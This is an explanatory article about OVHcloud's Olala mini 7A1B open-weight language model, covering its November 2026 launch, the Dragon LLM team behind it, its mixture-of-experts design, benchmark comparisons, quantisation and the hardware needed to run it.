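# Olala: OVHcloud's Open Language Model Trained on European Supercomputers

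## What did OVHcloud announce in November 2026?

Olala is a family of large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the French cloud company OVHcloud. The company first announced it publicly on 17 November 2026 in a press release, *OVH announces Olala mini 7A1B*. It presented Olala mini 7A1B as the first model in the family, set the official launch for its AI Summit two days later, and thanked the public authorities whose supercomputers it had used for training. The press release uses the name OVH, which is also the company's ticker on the Euronext stock exchange, while the summit's name and the company's websites use OVHcloud.

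OVHcloud's *Program* (2026) confirms that the summit took place in Paris on 19 November. It was the company's annual event under a new name, and Olala was only part of it. Telecompaper's *OVHcloud confirms AI shift with pre-release of OVHai Workspace* counted more than a dozen AI launches, among them OVHai Workspace, a communications suite that includes email and has Olala mini built in. OVHcloud released the suite in France as a free alpha (an early test version), and LeMagIT's *OVHai Workspace* (2026) judged that it still had to prove itself. People could also try the model on its own as a chatbot on a public web page, the Olala Playground, which Inside IT's *OVH lanciert eigenes europäisches Sprachmodell* (2026) linked to the day after the launch. One outside company, the search engine Qwant, was already using the model for its short "flash" answers.

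### How a language model works

A language model computes what is likely to come next in a piece of text. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words (in English, four tokens make roughly three words). It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and adds them using its own numbers. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the layers again to get the next. A 300-word answer takes about 400 of these rounds, so developers state speed in tokens per second.

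The numbers stored in the layers are the model's parameters, or weights. They start as random values, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, the first and by far the longest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and compare its probabilities at each point with the token that follows. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training software then calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the penalty, and shifts it slightly in that direction. The finished model's ability to handle grammar, facts and program code comes from a very large number of these small shifts.

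Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Given an exam question, it may well produce another question instead of an answer, because that is what tends to come next on a page. Developers therefore add a second stage, instruction training, in which they further adjust the same parameters using examples of requests paired with good responses. Chatbot users normally use only the resulting model, but developers who want to specialise a model for their own task sometimes prefer to start from the base model.

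Pre-training is expensive, so many companies download a base model that someone else has published and train it a little further. OVHcloud says it trained Olala "from scratch", starting from random parameters. In July 2026, OVHai LLM, the OVHcloud subsidiary that built Olala, featured models for financial work, Llama-Open-Finance-8B and Qwen-Open-Finance-R-8B, on its page on Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download models. Their names suggest that these earlier models, unlike Olala, were built on Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

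The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the user's question, any accompanying documents and the answer so far. OVHcloud says Olala mini's window is 32,000 tokens. That is about 24,000 words in English, or a fifty-page report, and usually fewer words in French.

The hardware matters because running a language model takes so much multiplication. A computer's ordinary processor, its CPU, has a modest number of powerful cores that can each do many kinds of work. A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of simpler units that carry out the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits a language model very well. A GPU on a graphics card also has memory separate from the computer's main memory. The model runs fast only if its parameters fit in that memory, so the card's memory size often determines whether somebody can use a given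 model at all.

### The name and the specification

In "7A1B", the 7 stands for seven billion total parameters and the A1B for one billion active parameters, which are those used to process any one token. The two numbers differ because the model uses a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a selection step sends each token through only a few of them.

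Every figure below is OVHcloud's own, from the press release. The French version, OVHcloud's *OVH annonce Olala mini 7A1B*, has the same numbers.

| Property | OVHcloud's figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 7 billion |
| Active parameters | 1 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 |
| Attention (how the model draws on earlier text) | Hybrid of two techniques, Differential-TPA and Mamba-3 |
| Number format | BF16 (two bytes per parameter) |
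| Context window | 32,000 tokens |
| Smallest GPU memory | 8 GB |
| Speed on an Nvidia RTX A4500 graphics card | 160 tokens per second |
| Speed on a standard processor without a GPU | 50 tokens per second |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |

The press release is loose on one point that affects how to read the table. In both languages OVHcloud wrote of one billion active parameters spread across 256 experts per layer, and ICTjournal's *OVHcloud dévoile un LLM compact destiné aux usages professionnels* (2026) repeated the phrase. Taken literally, that would mean every expert is at work all the time. Goodtech's *Olala mini 7A1B* has the version that fits the design: the full seven billion parameters are spread over the experts, and about one billion of them do the work at any moment. (Even this is slightly off, since some parameters lie outside the experts and process every token.)

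OVHcloud did not announce how many of the 256 experts process each token, but the figures in the table give an upper limit. If all seven billion parameters were in experts of equal size, the one billion active parameters would be a seventh of the total, or about 37 experts per layer. The true number must be lower, because some of the active parameters are outside the experts and are used for every token. If these came to half a billion, for illustration, the other half billion would come from the 6.5 billion parameters in the experts, or about 20 experts per layer. These estimates are rough because OVHcloud's totals are also rounded.

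OVHcloud also wrote that only a fraction of the model is used "for each request", and that this makes the model faster and reduces its memory use. The speed claim follows, since fewer active parameters mean less arithmetic per token. The memory claim is more doubtful, because the model selects experts afresh for every token. A request of several hundred tokens can easily use most of the seven billion parameters, so the computer has to keep all of them available. At two bytes each, they take up 14 GB. A graphics card with 8 GB cannot hold that, so running Olala mini on one requires either a compressed copy of the model or the use of the computer's main memory.

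The table includes no measure of quality. Goodtech remarked on launch day that OVHcloud had not yet published benchmark scores against competing models of similar size, so potential users knew the model's size and speed but had to judge the quality of its answers themselves.

### What OVHcloud released, and when

In the press release OVHcloud promised four things:

- the weights of Olala mini itself
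- the pre-trained base model
- a technical report
- the documents that show compliance with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence

OVHcloud planned to publish Olala on Hugging Face, where it already had a company page. In June 2026 that page showed no public models, but it listed OVHcloud as a verified "inference provider", a company that runs models on its own servers for other people to use. OVHcloud was handling about 76,000 requests a month in that role.

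The model files most likely went up on Hugging Face on launch day or within a few days of it, but none of the accounts cited here records the upload itself. On 17 November OVHcloud said Olala "will be available" on Hugging Face, but used the present tense for the weights and documents one paragraph later. On 19 November Goodtech expected the files that day and pointed readers to the company's page. On the morning of 20 November Inside IT still wrote that the model would become available. That could mean a delay, but the article follows the press release closely and may simply have kept its tense. By 25 November Olivier Debeugny, the head of OVHai LLM, was describing the models as on offer in a podcast interview, Monde Numérique's *Comment OVHcloud veut s'imposer en IA avec Olala* (2026).

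Debeugny also gave a higher count than the press release, saying in the interview that OVHcloud was launching five models, including Olala mini and variants specialised in translation and summarising. He did not list all five. Olala mini, its base model and one variant for each task would make four, if he was counting the base model separately. The fifth could be another specialised variant or a compressed copy of one of the others. The compressed copy is a guess from past practice, since OVHai LLM's page in July separately listed versions of both its finance models in FP8, a format that takes one byte per parameter instead of two. The two accounts firmly support only one general model, its base model, and specialised versions for two tasks.

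He called the models "open weight" rather than "open source", the term used in the press release. "Open weight" is a narrower term because it covers only the parameters, not the data and code used to produce them.

OVHcloud expects to release version 1.1, with a context window of 128,000 tokens, by the end of 2026. Version 2.0 is due after that. ICTjournal reported that it would exceed 100 billion parameters, and Rakt (2026), in *Une nouvelle IA française (qui n’est pas de Mistral) arrive*, gave a figure of at least 100 billion. That is more than fourteen times the size of Olala mini, and far too large for the desktop hardware that OVHcloud emphasized when promoting the first model.

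## Who built Olala, and what does OVHcloud want from it?

The team that built Olala has belonged to OVHcloud since the spring of 2026. Its head, Olivier Debeugny, founded it in 2011 as Lingua Custodia, after 18 years in the financial sector. The company sold machine translation to financial firms, whose documents are often too confidential for a public translation website. Debeugny told Monde Numérique that the company never had much money, and that this pushed it early on towards models that need little computing power.

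Lingua Custodia later renamed itself Dragon LLM and expanded into language models for regulated industries. OVHai LLM's Hugging Face page lists two products from this work: specialised models for customers' technical teams, and an online platform where other employees can translate, classify, summarise and compare technical documents. The company also won the Large AI Grand Challenge, a European Commission competition.

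### The acquisition

In a press release of 25 March, OVHcloud (2026) announced that it had signed a binding agreement to buy Dragon LLM, but gave no price. OVHcloud wanted Dragon LLM's experts in fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular task) so that it could offer generative AI to customers with sensitive data. In the same press release, OVHcloud launched its AI lab and described the deal as its first acquisition. That cannot be literally true, since it bought the German cloud firm gridscale in 2023, but it may have meant the first acquisition for the lab.

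OVHai LLM almost certainly became a subsidiary of OVH in April 2026, although its Hugging Face page gives the date as April 2025. OVHcloud didn't sign the agreement to buy it until March 2026. The sale had gone through by 17 June 2026, when the Reuters journalist Marchandon, in *France's OVHcloud plans frontier AI models to become Europe's second LLM player*, described Dragon LLM as recently acquired.

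On that day in June, Octave Klaba, OVHcloud's founder and chief executive, told Marchandon that a model using Jupiter, Europe's fastest supercomputer, had finished pre-training. The report of the interview does not name the model, but it is most likely Olala mini. If so, the longest stage of training ended less than three months after OVHcloud agreed to buy the team, and Dragon LLM had probably settled most of the design before the sale. LeMagIT's *avec Olala, OVH se prépare à se jeter dans le grand bain* (2026) describes Olala mini as both OVH's first language model and Dragon LLM's last, which fits this reading.

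### Dragon-3B, the model before Olala

Before the sale, the team tested a new design on a smaller model, Dragon-3B-Base-alpha, which has three billion parameters. Dragon LLM trained this base model on 3.5 trillion tokens.

Dragon-3B combines two ways of drawing on earlier text. Attention keeps a separate record of every earlier token, so it can recover exact details, but the record grows with the text. The other technique, Gated DeltaNet, keeps a single memory of fixed size, a grid of numbers *S*. Each new token comes with a key *k* (a list of numbers that works like a label) and a value *v* (the content to store under it). The model then updates the memory in two steps:

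1. It fades everything in the memory by multiplying it by a number α between 0 and 1: *S* ← α*S*. This is the "gate".
2. It looks up what the memory now holds under the key, *Sk*, and writes in only the difference from the new value: *S* ← *S* + β(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ. The difference is the "delta", and β sets how strongly the model writes it.

If the memory already holds the right value, the difference is zero and the second step changes nothing. This saves space, but a fixed grid still cannot hold every detail of a long document, so the designers kept some attention. Olala mini has the same kind of hybrid, but its designers replaced Gated DeltaNet with Mamba-3 and added the mixture of experts. They kept Dragon-3B's differential attention.

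Dragon LLM compared its model with two others of similar size, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. It ran the tests with lm-eval, a widely used open-source testing program, and gave the models no worked examples in the prompt. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Task | Dragon-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science questions | 50.00 | 51.28 | 52.56 |
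| ARC Easy | Easier school science questions | 76.01 | 75.97 | 76.81 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | 71.73 | 54.46 | 75.20 |
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 65.03 | 62.62 | 65.05 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 79.11 | 77.86 | 78.84 |
| SWDE | Extract facts from web pages | 89.92 | 91.99 | 88.03 |
| FDA | Extract facts from regulatory documents | 81.13 | 86.75 | 76.13 |
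| **Average** | | **73.27** | **71.56** | **73.23** |

Dragon-3B's average over the seven tests is 1.71 points higher than Qwen3-4B's, but only because it scores 17.27 points higher on HellaSwag. On the other six tests, Qwen3-4B averages 74.41 and Dragon-3B averages 73.53.

Qwen3-4B's HellaSwag score also looks wrong. It is 17 points below Dragon-3B's, while the two models are within six points of each other on every other test. The table may mix two kinds of score. For HellaSwag, lm-eval reports both a raw accuracy and one adjusted for the length of each possible ending, and for models of this size the adjusted figure is often almost 20 points higher. A raw score for Qwen3-4B beside adjusted scores for the other two models would produce about the gap in the table. This is a guess, but it matters for the overall ranking, because Qwen3-4B would have tied with Dragon-3B if its HellaSwag score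 had been 66.5.

The comparison with SmolLM3 looks sounder, and there the two models tie. Their averages differ by 0.04 points, far less than chance alone could produce (on ARC Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, the margin of error is about three points either way). SmolLM3 averages 69.69 on five of the seven tests and Dragon-3B 68.38, but Dragon-3B makes up the difference on the two extraction tests, SWDE and FDA, where the model has to find a particular fact in a text it has just read. That strength is useful to a company that sells document processing to banks.

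Dragon LLM drew a bolder conclusion from the table, that Dragon-3B performed as well as its rivals with three to five times less training data. Dragon-3B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the claim implies 10.5 to 17.5 trillion for the rivals. Hugging Face gives about 11 trillion for SmolLM3, which is within that range at 3.2 times as much as Dragon-3B. Alibaba gives about 36 trillion for Qwen3, roughly ten times as much, so the claim understates the difference for that model. These figures support the claim about training data, and the results on these seven tests are close enough to call similar.

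The cause of the saving is less clear. Dragon LLM credited its architecture, but the three models also differ in their training data, and better-chosen text can raise scores too. A fair test would include a conventional model of the same size trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens, but Dragon LLM's published table has no such model. The table also has no other hybrids, so it doesn't test Dragon LLM's claim that its design retains earlier words better than other hybrids do.

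The seven tests also don't cover mathematics, programming or languages other than English, to which developers of general models devote part of their extra data. Dragon LLM warned that, without further training, Dragon-3B performs poorly at tasks that need numerical precision, structured reasoning or specialist knowledge. There is good evidence that the team could match a respectable small model on basic English tasks with about a third of the data, but no evidence either way for harder tasks.

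Dragon LLM planned to follow this model with three- and seven-billion-parameter versions, each trained on more than ten trillion tokens, and then with chat and finance versions. Olala mini also has seven billion parameters in total, but it uses only a seventh of them for each token.

### From the June plan to the November launch

OVHcloud's ambitions grew quickly after the purchase. In March it talked about training and fine-tuning models for customers with sensitive data. On 17 June, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, Klaba told Marchandon that OVHcloud would train frontier models, the largest and most capable kind, because "if we don't master this technology, we can't guarantee our future." European companies were looking for alternatives to American and Chinese systems, and the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's best models had just made their search more urgent.

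Klaba also argued that better chips, better training methods and synthetic data (text that other models generate) had cut the cost of such a project from about €1 billion to between €150 million and €200 million. ICTjournal later described that sum as what OVHcloud wanted to invest, but in the Reuters interview Klaba gave it only as an estimate of the cost. He promised a family of models, since no single model does everything well, and said OVHcloud would not train them on its clients' data. He planned to release them as open source once they were good enough.

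On 20 October, the day OVHcloud published its annual results, two interviews gave different timetables, according to EconoTimes' *OVHcloud Reports 110 MW Available as AI Model Timetable Diverges* (2026). Reuters reported that Klaba expected the company's first AI model in early 2027. The newspaper La Tribune reported that he expected to publish a first version of a language model in late November 2026. The results gave no launch date.

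The dates probably belong to two different models. Olala mini came out in November, as La Tribune had reported. OVHcloud then said at the summit that version 2.0 would come out in early 2027, according to Journal du Net's *Modèles maison, OS IA, agents* (2026). Klaba may have thought of the larger model as the first real one, and Journal du Net regarded the November models mainly as a showcase for the team's skills. Reuters mentioned a mixture of experts, but that does not help identify the model, because Olala mini has the same design.

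Journal du Net also named the five models that Debeugny counted: base, instruction, translation, summary and mini. The one missing from the other accounts is therefore the instruction model. It is unclear how that model differs from Olala mini, which already answers users' requests and so must have had some instruction training. Journal du Net called mini the most compact of the five, which would make the others larger, but the press release mentions no larger model before version 2.0.

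OVHcloud released OVHai Workspace as an alpha, an earlier stage of testing than it had planned. In June the company had intended to release it as a beta at the November summit, EconoTimes noted.

Between March and the summit, OVHcloud expanded its plans for the lab to three research laboratories, Journal du Net reported. OVHai LLM develops the language models, a second works on voice with the team from the speech-recognition company Gladia, and a third works on storing and searching documents.

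### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

Version 1.1 is a modest update. Besides the longer context window, OVHcloud promised better mathematical reasoning, which was a weakness of Dragon-3B. The update had not been released by 19 November, and none of the coverage cited here reports a release since. OVHcloud has set itself a deadline of 31 December.

Version 2.0 is a much larger undertaking. Klaba told reporters at the summit that it would have between 100 and 300 billion parameters, Journal du Net reported, up to 43 times as many as Olala mini. At two bytes each, they would fill 200 to 600 GB of memory, so the model would need several data-centre GPUs. OVHcloud plans to build specialised models from it in three areas, which ICTjournal listed:

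- AI agents for businesses, meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools
- cloud DevOps, the work of developing software and keeping it running on servers
- cybersecurity, both defensive and offensive

The agents will power OVHai Workspace. OVHcloud also plans an encrypted version of Workspace with models that run on the user's own computer, so small models would still be useful after version 2.0 appears. Offensive security means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, which companies hire testers to do. It is hard to reconcile with Klaba's aim of open-sourcing the models, because attackers could download the parameters too.

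Version 2.0 is also meant to be an intermediate step. Klaba said, without giving a date, that OVHcloud would eventually train a model of around 3,000 billion parameters, because he thinks getting really far in cybersecurity, software development and round-the-clock operations takes more than 1,000 billion. Such a model would have over 400 times as many parameters as Olala mini and would take up about 6,000 GB at two bytes per parameter.

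OVHcloud intends to draw its training material from 27 years of logs that its operations teams have built up while running its servers. According to Journal du Net, the company will use them for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. A log of an old server failure could supply such a task if it shows both the symptoms and the repair that worked.

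Few AI developers have records like these, so the logs could be an advantage. They need a lot of preparation, because each one has to become a task that a program can score. OVHcloud says the logs are its own data and not its customers'. The two may be hard to separate, since a hosting company's logs routinely record what happens on machines that its customers rent.

OVHcloud also plans a suite of programming assistants similar to Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe, Klaba told the news agency AFP in an interview carried in The Brussels Times' *French company launches AI model Olala* (17 November 2026). He said Olala could already do some coding on its own. But a programming assistant has to read many files before it changes one, and Olala mini's current context window holds only some 3,000 lines of code, at about ten tokens per line. The tools will probably need at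 least version 1.1, and more likely version 2.0.

### How OVHcloud expects to earn money

Anyone may download Olala mini and run it without paying OVHcloud. Debeugny described two ways to earn money from it all the same in his interview with Monde Numérique. Customers can use the model on OVHcloud's servers and pay for each token, or they can pay OVHai LLM to specialise it on their own data. He singled out the second kind of work as a place where the company can create value. (It does not contradict the promise about client data, which concerns the general models. Here a customer pays for training on data it has chosen to supply.)

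OVHcloud is unlikely to earn much by charging per token for such a small model. At an illustrative price of €0.10 per million tokens, it would have to process ten trillion tokens to take in €1 million. The Apache 2.0 licence also lets competing cloud companies offer Olala mini on their servers, which would push the price down further. Specialisation is harder to copy because it depends on the team's experience.

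Debeugny has in mind customers like those of Lingua Custodia. Some cannot let their data leave their premises, and others have a narrow task that does not need a frontier model. His examples were sorting documents, recognising identity papers in the checks banks must run on new clients, and interpreting messages from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

ICTjournal reported that Klaba also wants OVHcloud's lab to supply models for the company's internal needs, so that the group does not depend only on what other labs choose to publish. If a model can take over part of the work of running half a million servers, it could pay for itself without outside sales.

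Klaba's public target is far bigger than the market Debeugny described. The Brussels Times reported that OVHcloud wants 100 million users, with no date given. Klaba pointed out that the company already has customers and a known brand. In March OVHcloud said it had 1.6 million customers, so the target is more than 60 users for each one. That ratio is less unrealistic than it looks, because one business customer can bring thousands of employees. But document processing for banks will not reach 100 million people. A product for the general public or for whole workforces might, and Workspace is the closest thing OVHcloud has to one.

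He also told AFP that OVHcloud would not raise funds for its AI plans because, unlike most AI start-ups, it already makes a profit. Investors value Mistral and Cohere, which The Brussels Times named as OVHcloud's most direct rivals, at more than €20 billion each. Begeek's *Ensemble des objectifs 2026 atteints* (2026) reproduces OVHcloud's results for the year to August 2026. Revenue was €1,145.1 million, up from €1,084.6 million, and adjusted EBITDA was €480.5 million. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and the falling value of equipment, which is one of the biggest costs for a company that owns its servers.

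Free cash flow, the money left after investment and interest payments, is a better guide to what OVHcloud can afford. The company reported a positive figure for the first time since it joined the stock exchange, but it was only €24.7 million. According to EconoTimes, OVHcloud reached that figure by adding back €49.5 million for components it bought ahead of schedule. Without that adjustment, free cash flow would have been about −€25 million.

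Klaba's estimate of €150 million to €200 million for a frontier project is therefore six to eight times OVHcloud's adjusted free cash flow for the year, or 13 to 17% of its revenue. Without selling new shares, OVHcloud could spread the cost over several years, borrow, or spend less on other things. The estimate may not cover a model with 3,000 billion parameters, a size Klaba spoke of publicly five months later.

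Electricity is less of a problem than money. EconoTimes reported that OVHcloud's data centres have 250 megawatts of connected power, of which 110 are available for expansion. Those 110 megawatts would run some 70,000 GPUs at about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and the rest of the server. €200 million would buy fewer than 7,000 GPUs at an assumed €30,000 each.

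## Why can it run on a desktop computer?

Olala mini runs fast on modest hardware because it uses a mixture of experts, so the computer reads only about a seventh of the parameters from memory for each token. The computer must still store all of them, so fitting the model onto an 8 GB graphics card also requires quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits.

### How a layer chooses its experts

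Olala mini has 36 layers, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of fact sheets on language model designs. Each layer first draws on earlier text and then sends the token through a mixture of experts, or MoE. A small matrix in each layer, called the router, picks 6 of the 256 experts for each token, and an additional shared expert processes every token. The developer k33g_org (2026) gives the same numbers in *Olala (by OVH), a MoE that can run on CPU*, citing the model card, which is the model's description on Hugging Face.

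When a token reaches the mixture of experts, it is a list of 1,536 numbers, *x*. The layer then works through these steps:

1. The router multiplies *x* by its own parameters to get a score *sᵢ* for each of the 256 experts.
2. The software keeps the six highest scores. The other 250 experts do nothing for this token.
3. It turns the six scores into weights that add up to one: *gᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*), where the sum runs over the six chosen experts.
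4. A matrix *D* compresses *x* from 1,536 numbers to 384, and each chosen expert *Eᵢ* processes the shorter list.
5. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results. A matrix *U* expands the sum back to 1,536 numbers.
6. The shared expert processes the full *x*, and the layer adds its output to the sum.

In one line:

*y* = *U* Σᵢ *gᵢ* *Eᵢ*(*Dx*) + *E*ₛₕₐᵣₑ𝒹(*x*)

The weighting in step 3 is the most common one. Some models score each expert separately on a scale from 0 to 1 instead, and Olala mini may do the same.

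Suppose a toy layer has four experts, uses two per token, and has no shared expert or compression. The router gives the experts scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0 for a token, so the software runs only experts 1 and 3. Since exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (4, 0) and expert 3 outputs (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54).

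Six experts per token is far below 37, the rough upper limit that OVHcloud's announced totals allow. The exact number makes it possible to work out how the model divides its parameters. Raschka puts the total at 6.8 billion and the active parameters at about one billion. Call the parameters in the 256 selectable experts *E* and all the others, which work on every token, *S*, both in billions:

- *S* + *E* = 6.8
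- *S* + (6/256)*E* = 1.0

The solution is *E* ≈ 5.94 and *S* ≈ 0.86. So the six chosen experts contribute only about 140 million of the billion active parameters, and the same 860 million work on every token. These include the attention and Mamba-3 parts of each layer, the shared experts, and a table that turns the final list of numbers into a score for each of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. That table alone has 151,936 × 1,536 = 233 million parameters. (The split is approximate because the active count is a rounded figure. If it were really 0.95 or 1.05 billion, *S* would be 0.81 or 0.91.)

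Olala mini's overall proportions are not unusual. Trinity Nano, from the American company Arcee, has six billion parameters and activates one billion of them (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*).

### Why 256 small experts?

Splitting the layer into many small experts lets Olala mini combine narrow skills more flexibly, and makes each expert less likely to mix unrelated ones. The model chooses six of 256 experts for each token, which allows about 369 billion combinations. Merging the experts in pairs and choosing three of 128 would require the same amount of arithmetic but allow only 341,376 combinations.

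Compressing the token's list to 384 numbers makes these small experts even smaller. An expert's matrices need one row or column for every number that comes in or goes out, so an expert that works on 384 numbers needs a quarter of the parameters of one that works on 1,536 with the same internal width. Dividing 5.94 billion parameters by 36 layers and 256 experts gives about 640,000 parameters per expert. The compression loses some detail, which the full-width shared expert can partly make up for.

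Small experts also have practical drawbacks. The router has to score more of them, although its 256 × 1,536 parameters per layer come to just 14 million over the whole model. The processor has to fetch many small blocks from different places in memory instead of a few large ones, which usually uses memory less efficiently.

Two larger models activate only about 4% of their parameters per token, compared with 15% for Olala mini, even though their routers select a similarly small fraction of the experts. Raschka lists 16 of 896 selectable experts per token for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 6 of 384 for a German-English model from Aleph Alpha. The percentages of active parameters differ because experts make up nearly all of a very large model, while the vocabulary table and the other parts of the layers take up a bigger share of a small one.

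All these designs need some form of load balancing during training. The router's choices are random at first, and training improves only the experts it picks. The router then picks those experts even more often, and in the worst case it uses only a handful of experts while the rest stay nearly untrained.

A common remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use:

*L* = *N* Σᵢ *fᵢPᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* is the share of assignments that expert *i* receives, and *Pᵢ* is the average probability that the router gives it. If the work is spread evenly over 256 experts, every *fᵢ* and *Pᵢ* is 1/256 and *L* is 1. If six experts split all the assignments and probability equally, *L* is 256 × 6 × (1/6)² = 42.7. Training adds a small multiple of *L* to the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions, which pushes the router to spread work more evenly across the experts.

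If the penalty is too strong, the router chooses unsuitable experts to even out their use. Some developers therefore leave out the penalty and instead add a small bonus to the scores of underused experts, which they adjust during training. In its announcement, OVHcloud does not say which method it used for Olala mini.

On a desktop computer with one user, poor balance among the experts would hardly affect speed, since the processor reads six experts per layer whichever ones they are. It would waste memory, though, because rarely used experts take up as much room as the others.

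### Fitting the model into 8 GB

In BF16, the format in OVHcloud's announcement, the model's 6.8 billion parameters take up 13.6 GB, so they don't fit on an 8 GB graphics card. They would need 6.8 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 3.4 GB at 4 bits.

Quantisation saves this space by rounding the parameters. The software splits them into small blocks of, say, 32, and stores one scale for each block and a small whole number for each parameter. For example, if a block contains 0.12, −0.30, 0.07 and 0.21, and the whole numbers can run from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.30/7 = 0.043 and the stored numbers are 3, −7, 2 and 5. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.13, −0.30, 0.09 and 0.21. Each whole number takes 4 bits, and a 16-bit scale shared by 32 parameters adds half a bit to each, so a parameter takes 4.5 bits instead of 16.

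The rounding errors make the model's answers slightly worse. According to the documentation of llama.cpp, the most common program for running models on personal computers, developers usually measure this loss of quality with perplexity and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Perplexity is *e* raised to the model's average penalty (the −ln *p* used in training) on a sample of text. If the average penalty rises from 2.00 to 2.02, perplexity rises from 7.39 to 7.54, or by 2%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that the original and quantised models give to the whole vocabulary, so it also captures changes that don't affect which token is most likely. OVHcloud's announcement gives neither figure for Olala mini.

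OVHai LLM published quantised files of Olala mini on Hugging Face in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format. k33g_org used the smallest, a 6 GB file whose name ends in "q5_k_m". According to the model card, the model needs 6 to 14 GB of memory, depending on the file, and runs on a laptop, including an Apple M1 or a PC without a GPU. The 6 GB figure matches the q5_k_m file, and the 14 GB figure matches BF16.

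OVHcloud almost certainly arrived at its 8 GB figure this way. On an 8 GB card, the smallest file leaves about 2 GB free for the program's working space and the key-value cache, which is attention's record of the text so far. An 8-bit copy would take about 7.2 GB including the scales, which would be a tight fit.

At 6 GB, the file is surprisingly large for the "q5_k_m" format, which normally averages a little under 6 bits per parameter and would give about 4.8 GB. This file averages 7 bits. The compressed experts may be the reason. The "k" formats pack parameters in blocks of 256, and a row of 384 doesn't divide evenly into those blocks, so llama.cpp uses a larger format for those matrices. The same problem would make a 4-bit file bigger than expected, which might be why OVHai LLM had not published one by 21 November.

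An 8 GB card can also work with the full BF16 parameters if the experts stay in the computer's main memory, where the CPU does their share of the arithmetic. The 860 million parameters used for every token take up only 1.7 GB, so they fit easily on the card. llama.cpp has an option for this, `--cpu-moe`, which Flesch (2026) tested in *Auto-héberger ses LLM (IA)* with other models on a 12 GB card. OVHai LLM's version probably has the option too, since it is a modified copy of llama.cpp.

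Olala mini should suit this arrangement well. For each token, the CPU would need to read only the six experts chosen in each layer, about 0.28 GB in all. The computer would need about 12 GB of main memory for the experts on top of what its other programs use, but most desktop computers sold in recent years have at least 16 GB.

### Can an ordinary processor reach 50 tokens per second?

When a computer generates text for one person, the processor reads each active parameter from memory for every token and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. It can't keep the parameters in its built-in cache between tokens, because they take up one or two gigabytes and the cache typically holds tens of megabytes. At 50 tokens per second, a billion active parameters need about 100 billion operations per second, which a modern desktop CPU can easily handle.

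Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from memory per second, usually limits the model's speed. point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need*, an account of running models on an old server processor, notes that computation on a CPU takes little time compared with reading the parameters. The maximum speed in tokens per second is therefore the bandwidth divided by the amount of data read per token.

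A typical recent desktop has two channels of DDR5-5600 memory. Each channel makes 5.6 billion transfers of 8 bytes per second, so together they deliver 89.6 GB/s. The RTX A4500, the graphics card in OVHcloud's other speed claim, has a bandwidth of 640 GB/s. The table gives the maximum tokens per second each allows.

| Format | Data read per token | Dual-channel DDR5-5600 | RTX A4500 |
|---|---|---|---|
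| BF16 | 2.0 GB | 45 | 320 |
| 8 bits | 1.0 GB | 90 | 640 |
| OVHai LLM's 6 GB file (about 7 bits) | 0.88 GB | 102 | 726 |
| 4 bits | 0.5 GB | 179 | 1,280 |

In BF16, OVHcloud's 50 tokens per second would require 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than this desktop's theoretical maximum. With the 6 GB file, the same speed requires 44 GB/s, about half the maximum, which is quite plausible for well-written software. A conventional seven-billion-parameter model in BF16 would read all 13.6 GB for every token and could not exceed 7 tokens per second.

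OVHcloud did not name the processor, number format or software behind its speed figure, and Aubard (2026), in *Qwant utilise déjà Olala mini. Que change l'IA française d'OVHcloud ?*, cautioned that the speed depends on the configuration. Because OVHcloud runs data centres, its "standard processor" could also be a server chip. A server with eight channels of DDR5-4800 memory has 307 GB/s of bandwidth, comfortably enough for 50 tokens per second in BF16. The claim is plausible for a good desktop running a quantised version of the model, or for a server running it unquantised.

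Older machines are unlikely to match it. Two channels of DDR4-3200, common in PCs from around 2020, deliver 51 GB/s, which limits the 6 GB file to a theoretical 58 tokens per second. An Apple M1, with 68 GB/s, could reach at most 77. Real programs rarely get close to these limits, but both machines should still generate text at a comfortable reading speed, since a person reading 250 words a minute reads fewer than six tokens per second.

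Poor settings can also leave a computer several times short of the limits in the table. On a forum for users of Ampere's server processors, lu_zero (2026) ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with three billion active parameters, on 96 threads (parallel streams of work) and got only 7.34 tokens per second. At about 4.5 bits per parameter, the machine had to read about 1.7 GB per token, so it was using around 12 GB/s, a small fraction of what a server's memory can normally deliver. Another user, quocbao, advised cutting the number of threads to about 32, because too many threads run into the memory bottleneck.

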